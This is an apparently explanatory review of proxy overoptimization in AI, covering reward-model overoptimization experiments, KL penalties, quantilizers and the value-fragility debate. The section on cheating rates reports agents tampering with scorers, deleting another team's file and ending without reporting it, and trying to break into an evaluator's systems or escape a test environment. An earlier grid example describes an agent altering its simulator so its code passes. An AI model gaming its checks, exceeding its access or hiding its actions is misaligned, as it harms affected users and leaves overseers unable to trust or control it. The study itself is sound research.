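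Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. Total utility starts at 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so anyone judging the system by these early results would approve of it. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, which reduces utility to 14.1.

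Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the final result can be arbitrarily bad. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads either to a state that resources don't allow or to one that people find very bad. Mathematically, for every utility level u, the set of states that resources allow and that have utility of at least u must be *compact*, meaning roughly that it includes its edge and doesn't stretch to infinity. Diminishing returns are one common reason this condition holds. The second is that some ignored attribute has a low enough minimum.

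An example from Neth illustrates the second condition. People value happiness x and beauty y equally, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best total is about 6.6, with 3.3 of each. An agent that maximizes happiness alone drives beauty to its minimum. If the minimum is 0, the total is about 4.2. Lowering the minimum to −10 gains the agent only 0.07 more happiness, but the total drops to −5.7.

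Neth mainly objects that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and beauty can't go below 0, the agent raises utility slightly, from 4 to about 4.2. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. An incomplete proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

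Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some ignored attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Full optimization of the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are today. For instance, if happiness and beauty both start at 3, the condition holds because the total is 6 now and at most about 4.2 once beauty reaches 0. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for it if none of them had any significance. This version seems more useful to an assessor, who can ask whether the world would be worse than today without each omitted attribute.

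Neth also notes that the model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. It doesn't cover proxies with the wrong weights, proxies that merely correlate with value, or errors like the misjudged stepping stone in the example from Marklund and colleagues. The difference between omitting an attribute and underweighting it matters for tolerance. In the example of happiness and beauty, an agent that gave beauty a tenth of the weight of happiness would stop at a total of about 5, however low beauty could go, whereas an agent that gave it no weight would do unlimited damage if beauty had no minimum. Giving every attribute some weight can therefore matter far more than weighting most of them very accurately, at least when neglected attributes become easy to restore.

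Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement at first have more than three times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises people's utility. Once all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the optimization. In general, people can choose the most sensitive attributes, let the agent optimize them for a short time, and then choose again.

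Updating the proxy guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing, lets people make the updates, and changes the world slowly enough that they can do so before the proxy stops being a good guide. If the agent might destroy ignored attributes for no gain, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. If people can also make the agent hold the ignored attributes constant, they can eventually reach the best possible state by pairing the most and least sensitive attributes at each step.

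Neth doubts that people could often do this. They would have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute to choose the right ones, but they use proxies because they can't measure everything. He prefers the looser rule of stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy. People would still have to notice the decline and work out that the agent caused it, which may be difficult if the harm appears years later. The looser rule still seems more realistic, but it would fail if an agent did its damage before anyone could judge the results.

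### How much an objective has to specify

A capable agent may be able to bring about states of the world that nobody thought about when setting its objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information about people's values an objective must contain to remain safe in that situation. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, and an agent that learns how its environment works and then does whatever scores highest.

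In this model, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines, and only a competent agent can do that badly. The higher baseline is what an agent achieves if it knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The lower baseline is what a highly capable agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary objective. It might rearrange the world into something people couldn't live in.

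A restaurant version of the paper's simplest case shows where the bound comes from. You have severe allergies, and a friend will fetch you a meal from one of 1,000 restaurants, but you don't know which one. No two restaurants share a dish, and only one dish in 1,000 is safe. Your friend will follow your written ranking of dishes exactly. An arbitrary ranking gives you a 0.1% chance of a safe meal, and you want at least 50%.

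Raising the chance from 0.1% to 50% at one restaurant takes about 4 bits of information about which dishes are safe. Since you don't know where your friend will go, the ranking has to contain about 4 bits for each restaurant, or 4,000 in total. With a million restaurants, it would need 4 million. In symbols, if r* is what people value and r̂ is the agent's objective, the information that r̂ contains about r* must satisfy

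I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖q),

where

D(v‖q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂[(1 − v)/(1 − q)].

Here v is the safety threshold (0.5 in the example) and q is the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective (0.001). The general theorem adds half a standard deviation to q. D(v‖q) is the information needed to find a good enough outcome in one situation, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. In the example p is 1/1,000, so 1/p is the number of restaurants you have to plan for.

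The factor 1/p measures how unpredictable the agent's options are, not how many it has. An agent that could produce any outcome would have p = 1, and its designers would need to identify only one good outcome. The difficult case is an agent powerful enough to reach extraordinary states but limited to what its circumstances allow.

Marklund and colleagues apply the bound to an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there would be others. An outcome here is a whole future of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. A sufficient plan would need to cover perhaps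 millions or billions of outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues consider prohibitive.

That estimate seems too pessimistic, because most of a terabyte of logs describes things nobody cares about. D(v‖q) depends on the share of outcomes that are safe, not on the length of their descriptions. If one outcome in a million were safe and p were one in a billion, the bound would be about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store more than 1,000 times as much, and information from both pre-training and human feedback counts toward the bound. A terabyte for each of a million outcomes would far exceed what such a network could hold, but the theorem is compatible with that case too.

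Its most important assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, as if knowing that one dish is safe wouldn't help you predict whether another is. Real allergies follow patterns, so a note that reads "no nuts" applies to many menus. Human values also have patterns, which is why people can judge situations they have never encountered.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and values are independent across groups. The same bound holds, but p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable together or not at all.

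The argument depends mostly on that step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million. If they are all attainable in the same circumstances, p remains one in a million, and a threshold of 0.5 with q at 0.001 still requires 4 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement drops to about 6 bits. The actual requirement is probably somewhere between these and depends on the group. "A grid that runs exactly like this one, with 3% fewer outages" may often be out of reach. "The agent stops and hands control back to the operators" is almost always available, and if people value all such outcomes about equally, an objective that ranks them first needs very little information to be safe. An agent with that objective would also be useless, so the practical difficulty is specifying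 one that is both safe and valuable.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. People may like states close to the present, which are fairly easy to reach, or destruction may be easier to achieve than improvement. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent gets its objective once and pursues it without restraint. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as a remedy, and prove that a sufficiently restrained agent can improve on the starting point even with a poor objective.

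### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can start by finding out how many options a system effectively searches. For a coding assistant that writes 100 patches and submits the highest-scoring one, that number is at least 100. Training adds to this, because it has already shifted the system towards outputs that score well. KL divergence measures the effects of training and of picking the best output on one scale. Picking the best of n gives a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 12.8 for the best of a million. A system whose search grows from one release to the next needs a new assessment even if its objective hasn't changed.

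The assessor should then list what the objective omits. For the coding assistant, which is scored on passing tests, the list might include readable code, security and reviewers' time. To apply Neth's condition, the assessor can ask whether the firm would be worse off than today if one of these fell as low as it could go. Unreadable code would be fairly tolerable, since someone can rewrite it, but the worst security failure may mean losing every customer's data. The assessor should also ask whether the objective gives each item any weight, and whether anyone would notice its decline in time to change the objective.

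The distribution of errors is the hardest part to establish. The assessor needs to know how large the errors are among the highest-scoring options, and whether bad options have larger errors than good ones. Measuring this requires a judgement of true value that doesn't come from the proxy. An average error of zero isn't enough, as the example with middling options shows. A histogram of scores is a start, but 16,000 samples are too few to show much about an error that occurs once in ten million. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a diagnostic based on the tail of the scores, but presents it as a check to run before deployment alongside independent verification of the right answers.

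Researchers disagree about whether such checks can locate the point where more optimization starts to hurt. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate it in advance for general-purpose systems, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. Yano and colleagues estimate it for questions with checkable answers, without knowing which answers are right. They fit two normal curves to the scores, treat the higher-scoring group as the right answers, and stop sampling near n*. The method is sensible when right answers score higher on average. If a reward model gives higher scores to a popular misconception, the method will label the wrong answers as right, and an assessor who relies on it will allow more search where search does harm.

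## Testing the effect in trained systems, and limiting optimization

If the theory is right, stronger optimization of a flawed proxy should often help at first and then do harm. Two experiments published in 2022 tested for this pattern in trained systems, and researchers still build on both.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments. Their tasks were to drive some of the cars on a busy road network, set social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and play the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, the researchers chose a true reward, trained agents on a flawed proxy for it, and scored the results by the true reward.

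Their nine proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, others used the wrong measure for a concern or left the concern out, and one covered only part of the road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did true reward fall as agents grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
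| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No |
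| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of the patient's costs | Measure | Yes, gradually |

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size.

The clearest case is a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Suppose all 20 cars travel at 50 mph if the agent merges, and the other 19 travel at 60 mph if it doesn't. Stopping then raises the average speed from 50 to 57 mph, even though the agent's car never arrives.

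Testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning. A high correlation between proxy and true reward wouldn't have been reassuring either, because most of the harmful proxies correlated positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

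Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm as networks grew, compared with four of the other five. This fits the earlier argument that leaving something out is usually worse than underweighting it, but nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. Which proxies appeared harmless also depended on how Pan and colleagues varied capability. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered true reward.

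Some of the harm is also debatable. The larger insulin agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices in the study, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Patients might disagree about whether that treatment is worthwhile, depending on how easily they can afford insulin.

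### Measuring the rise and fall

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents can do more harm with the same proxy, but they didn't give a formula for how much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, judge 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these judgements. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

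They optimized either by picking the best of n answers (best-of-n sampling) or by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly changes the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. These curves fitted the results:

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the original language model scores 0. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimized models. α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. The subscripts bon and RL mark best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which each have their own α and β. The second curve is probably inaccurate very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

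The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is gone. If a better reward model halved β, the gold score would peak at that same d = 5, with a value of 2.5.

Larger reward models did bring this kind of improvement. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as reward models grew, while β fell smoothly. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also fit later results for up to 60,000.

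Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimization pushes the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall.

One result seems to conflict with Pan's. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance d, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A likely explanation is that a larger network helped Pan's agents find new tricks, while in Gao's experiment it mostly improved the starting point, and d measured the optimization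 separately. Two model sizes are too few to settle the matter.

The experiment also uses the gold model in place of human raters, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. This second mismatch is left out of the experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward.

### Repeating the experiment with newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A penalty on long answers didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

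In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent kind of reward, in which a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer is clear and well organized. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with this reward, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the models on a separate set of questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

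On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose.

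Bigger models' scores didn't drop more than smaller models' scores in this experiment. The table compares each model's best score from the stronger judge with its average over steps 400–600.

| Parameters | Medical: best | Medical: late average | Science: best | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
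| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter model lost the smallest share of its best score on both sets of questions. Even after its decline, it did better than the smaller models.

A reward model can also do well in tests and still be a poor target for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference model. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the reference model.

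In one case, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to about 83%. A writer trained against the improved judge reached a rating of 803, on a scale like the one used in chess, and then fell to 501. A writer trained against the untrained judge was at 542 by the same step. The improved judge therefore produced a much better writer if developers stopped near the peak, but a slightly worse one if they kept training to that step. These ratings come from a reference model that learned from Reddit votes, so they are weak evidence about what human readers would prefer. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

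### How often current models cheat

Such experiments hold a proxy fixed and optimize it harder. Commercial models, however, differ in training as well as capability, and the more capable ones don't always behave worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives cheating rates for 20 models as of December 2026. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

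*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts actions such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary to finish a job. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

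*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found no clear link between capability and how often models tried to cheat. Every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried at least some of the time, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train each model. Its figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

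Capability therefore doesn't determine the size of a model's flaw. Tolerance also depends on how much harm each instance of cheating does, which the cheating rate doesn't measure. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 79 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but if people gave Astra jobs in which cheating did 100 times as much damage, Astra would cause more expected harm per job. Suppose the limit is an expected loss of £1 per job. If cheating costs £100 on average, people can tolerate a rate of 1%, and Astra's 0.8% is acceptable. If it costs £10,000, the tolerable rate falls to 0.01%, and Astra's rate is 80 times too high.

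AISI similarly warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model it tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A weaker agent that was just as willing to cheat would probably have failed.

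### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop training early. On Yang's medical questions, stopping at step 240 would have given the best result. The training judge's score was still rising then, so the developers couldn't use it to tell when to stop. They needed the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much to run, and an equivalent judge may not exist for tasks that people can't assess well.

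When the peak is uncertain, Gao's curves suggest that it is better to stop too soon than too late. With best-of-n sampling, stopping at half the ideal distance brings 75% of the maximum gain. Twice the ideal distance loses all of it, and three times leaves the system worse than it started by three times the maximum gain. The reinforcement-learning curve is gentler, with about 85% of the maximum gain at half the ideal distance and about 61% at twice the distance.

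Aouad and colleagues propose that the limit on KL divergence should rise roughly with the natural logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Ten times as much data raises the limit by about 2.3, which lets developers using best-of-n sampling safely search about ten times as many answers.

New feedback can postpone the peak too. Gao and colleagues consider training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

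R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Under this formula, the best distance and the highest gold score are both k times as large as before. The gain can't continue indefinitely, and people have to supply new judgements each round, but it gives developers a reason to update a proxy instead of just optimizing it less.

Yang and colleagues made the proxy harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. With half the criteria ignored, the largest model averaged 57.4% on science questions late in training, compared with 50.4% without the change. Its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change, so the method reduced the need to stop training early but did not remove it.

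### Staying close to a trusted policy

A KL penalty keeps a system close to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that developers trust. In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It raised proxy scores at a given distance from the trusted policy but did not measurably improve gold scores, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be much too loose or too strict for another.

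Marklund and colleagues prove that some restraint of this kind can turn a dangerous objective into a useful one, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Let P₀ choose at random among the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about people's values. The restrained agent chooses the probabilities P that maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P‖P₀),

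where λ is the strength of optimization. At λ = 0 the agent simply follows P₀. The theorem covers an objective that may contain only a small amount of information about human values. However small the amount, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which people do better than under P₀. The main condition is that some of the policies in P₀ are sometimes better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

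The railway agent shows the same pattern if it starts from a sensible policy. Suppose human operators choose the crash 1% of the time and each of the other three settings 33% of the time. The agent still rates the crash at 1.0 and everything else correctly. When restrained, it chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, with λ in place of k.

| Strength λ | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
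|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 2.5 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |

Moderate optimization helps because the agent moves probability from the worse safe settings to the best one before the crash becomes likely. But even at the best strength, people get 0.82 instead of the 0.90 that a flawless agent would eventually reach, and they have to accept a 6% chance of a crash. To keep that chance at or below 2%, they have to stop at about λ = 2.5, where they get 0.74.

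Goldilocks' Law doesn't guarantee that every flawed proxy has a useful λ. The initial effect of optimization on human value equals the covariance between the proxy and human value across the starting policy's choices. With the operators' policy, this covariance is about 0.04, so a little optimization helps. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, it is −0.01, and even slight optimization reduces human value. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and developers can't calculate the covariance without knowing the human values that the proxy was supposed to replace.

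### Choosing at random from the best options

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimization with a firmer guarantee. It ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by their proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability, and picks among them at random. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

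E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under the trusted policy].

The bound holds even if nobody has identified the cost or included it in the proxy. It also rules out the trick that defeats a KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed.

On the railway, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the crash, the best setting and about half of the second-best. It chooses the crash 2% of the time, the best setting 66% and the second-best 32%, which gives an expected human value of 0.82. Because the agent ranks the crash first, it is twice as likely as under the operators' policy, the maximum the bound allows. At the same 2% risk, the KL penalty gives an expected human value of only 0.74.

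People can use the rule to turn a limit on loss into a limit on optimization. Suppose a firm's staff make plans with hidden costs averaging £50, and the firm can accept an average of £1,000. Any q of at least 50/1,000, or 5%, is safe. If the proxy scores of the staff's plans follow a normal distribution, the top 5% average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the firm accepted an average cost of £10,000, q could be as low as 0.5%, but the average score would rise only to about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

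The guarantee is only as good as the trusted policy. If staff already choose plans that do serious hidden harm, a quantilizer can multiply that harm. A language model that imitates the staff may also make rare mistakes that no human would make, and these could score well on the proxy. The bound applies to each choice separately, so an agent that makes a million choices can still do a lot of harm in total.

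Quantilization also limits what the agent can achieve, because the rule that makes unforeseen disasters unlikely also makes unforeseen breakthroughs unlikely. Marklund and colleagues note that much of the promise of superintelligent systems lies in doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. Suppose human researchers would come up with a working cure once in a trillion plans. A quantilizer with q at 1% would choose a working cure at most once in 10 billion tries, even if its proxy could recognize the cure perfectly.

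## Deciding whether slightly different values really lead far apart

Stopping early and choosing at random from the best options both give up much of what a powerful agent could achieve. Such limits are less necessary if small errors in values have small effects. *Value fragility* is the claim that slightly different values, optimized very hard, lead to very different outcomes. If that is true in general, people can tolerate almost no misalignment in a very powerful agent.

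### Losing one value entirely

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that slightly different values lead to very different futures. He argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless something with detailed human values shapes it. For example, a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they match reality, so it would feel that it had helped a friend when it hadn't. A third might value everything people do except conscious experience, and make great discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be ruinous, but not that this is true of every value.

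Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a product of evolution and not a requirement of intelligence. Most agents that maximize something would explore only while exploring improved their results, and then repeat the best thing they had found. They also wouldn't add boredom to their values, because only an agent that already had that value would miss it.

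MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the research institute Yudkowsky founded, adds a comparison with telephone numbers. Dialling nine of his ten digits correctly won't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to him. But this comparison assumes what it is supposed to show. Phone companies assign numbers arbitrarily, so having similar numbers doesn't make people similar. With map coordinates, an error in the fifth decimal place of a latitude puts you only a few metres away, while an error in the first digit can put you in another country. Nobody has established whether human values are more like phone numbers or map coordinates.

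Yudkowsky's examples also remove a whole dimension of value, which isn't obviously a small change. In MIRI's milder version, aliens whose setting for boredom is "much lower" than ours might spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

A simple model shows the difference between weakening boredom and removing it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible experiences, with qualities q spread evenly between 0 and 1. People value n repeats of an experience at q√n, so 100 repeats are worth only ten times as much as one. The agent values them at qnᵃ, where a higher exponent a means less boredom, and it divides a large fixed budget of repeats to maximize its total value. It gives each experience a share proportional to q^{1/(1−a)} if a < 1, or gives everything to the best one if a = 1.

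| Agent's exponent a | Value it puts on 100 repeats, compared with one | Share of the best possible value people get: 1,000 experiences | The same, with 1,000,000 experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as people) | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 63 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 95 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 (no boredom) | 100 | 5% | 0.2% |

An agent with much less boredom than people still gives them 82% of the best possible value, and this share doesn't fall as more experiences become possible. An agent with no boredom does worse as the number of possible experiences grows. In this model, Yudkowsky's claim holds for removing a value but not for weakening it moderately.

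The pixel colours point to another, more worrying error, in which the agent has the right value at the right strength but a slightly wrong idea of what counts as "different". Suppose it dislikes repetition exactly as much as people do, but counts a million recoloured versions of the best experience as a million different experiences. It will spend more than 99.9% of its budget on them, and people will get about 7% of the best possible value.

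### Learning values from examples

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the effect of removing a component of human values entirely doesn't show much about smaller changes. The same reasoning would make human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong. Someone listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose, but systems that learn from many examples rarely make such omissions. Almost none of the portraits on a website of machine-generated faces looked deformed to Grace, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI learns faces could plausibly carry them out better than she does.

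The usual reply is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximizer would look for the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that a neural network responds to most strongly, they often get patterns that no person would recognize. Suppose one generated image in 1,000 is green goo, and a face detector scores goo above every real face. Someone who generates a single image will get goo 0.1% of the time, but someone who generates 10,000 and keeps the highest-scoring one will get it almost every time.

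Nobody has to search that way, as defenders of the comparison point out, but an agent that only produces typical human plans will, like a quantilizer, rarely find solutions that people would almost never propose. Developers who want such solutions usually train the system to score well on some reward, so Gao's curves apply again. The faces are therefore good evidence about agents that imitate, but much weaker evidence about agents that maximize. Photographs also show the whole face, while records of human choices cover only situations people have already been in.

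Grace's challenge is harder to answer when she asks for an example of values so close to human ones that an AI system would still hold them after extensive training, yet disastrous. She considers an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, and one that sees how little people change things, concludes that they like the world as it is, and crushes attempts to improve it. The recoloured experiences are another candidate. Whether training would leave such an error in place is an empirical question, and Grace accepts that training could go badly if a system understood its situation and only pretended to share its trainers' values. Its real values could then be almost anything. But that would be a large misalignment that looks small, so it doesn't show how much harm a small one does.

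### Fragile to which changes, under which conditions?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thinks much of this debate is confused because "is value fragile?" is an incomplete question. In his view, fragility measures sensitivity, like a bridge's sensitivity to wind, which depends on how strong the wind is and how the bridge is built. Someone who calls value fragile therefore has to say which changes to an agent's values they have in mind, and how the agent and the world around it turn values into outcomes.

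To put this in symbols, let u be human values and u′ a changed version. Let D(u′) be the future that results when an agent with values u′ acts under conditions D, and let V be the value of a future by people's standard. Value is fragile to a set of changes under D if

V(D(u)) − V(D(u′))

is large for typical u′ in that set. Changing D can change the answer even if u′ stays the same. A quantilizer and a maximizer with identical flawed values can produce very different futures. Turner's other example is the recommender system, which he thinks would have taken less control of people's attention in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well.

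Some of his critics would rather leave out the conditions and focus on the measure of distance, so that people could settle the matter once and reuse the answer. The railway agent's single error showed how much the choice of measure matters. A system may also store close together two ideas that people consider far apart. But even a good measure of distance isn't enough without the conditions. For example, the agent with no boredom loses 95% of the possible value when it can choose among 1,000 experiences and 99.8% when it can choose among a million.

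There is one fairly general reason for optimism. If human value changes smoothly around the best future, and the agent's favourite future lies a distance δ away from it, people lose approximately

½hδ²,

where h measures how sharply value falls in that direction. Halving the distance cuts the loss to a quarter. With h at 2, a shift of 0.1 costs only 0.01, but with h at 200 it costs 1. People can therefore accept much larger errors about things they barely care about. The formula doesn't help if the agent's favourite future is somewhere else entirely, which is what happens when it makes the extreme errors described by Cross and colleagues.

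### Must the match be nearly perfect?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, in which two sets of values agree about familiar options but not across a far larger range of options, so that the best option by one set is no better than a random option by the other. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because it still doesn't explain when and why the two sets stop agreeing. They needn't stop if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

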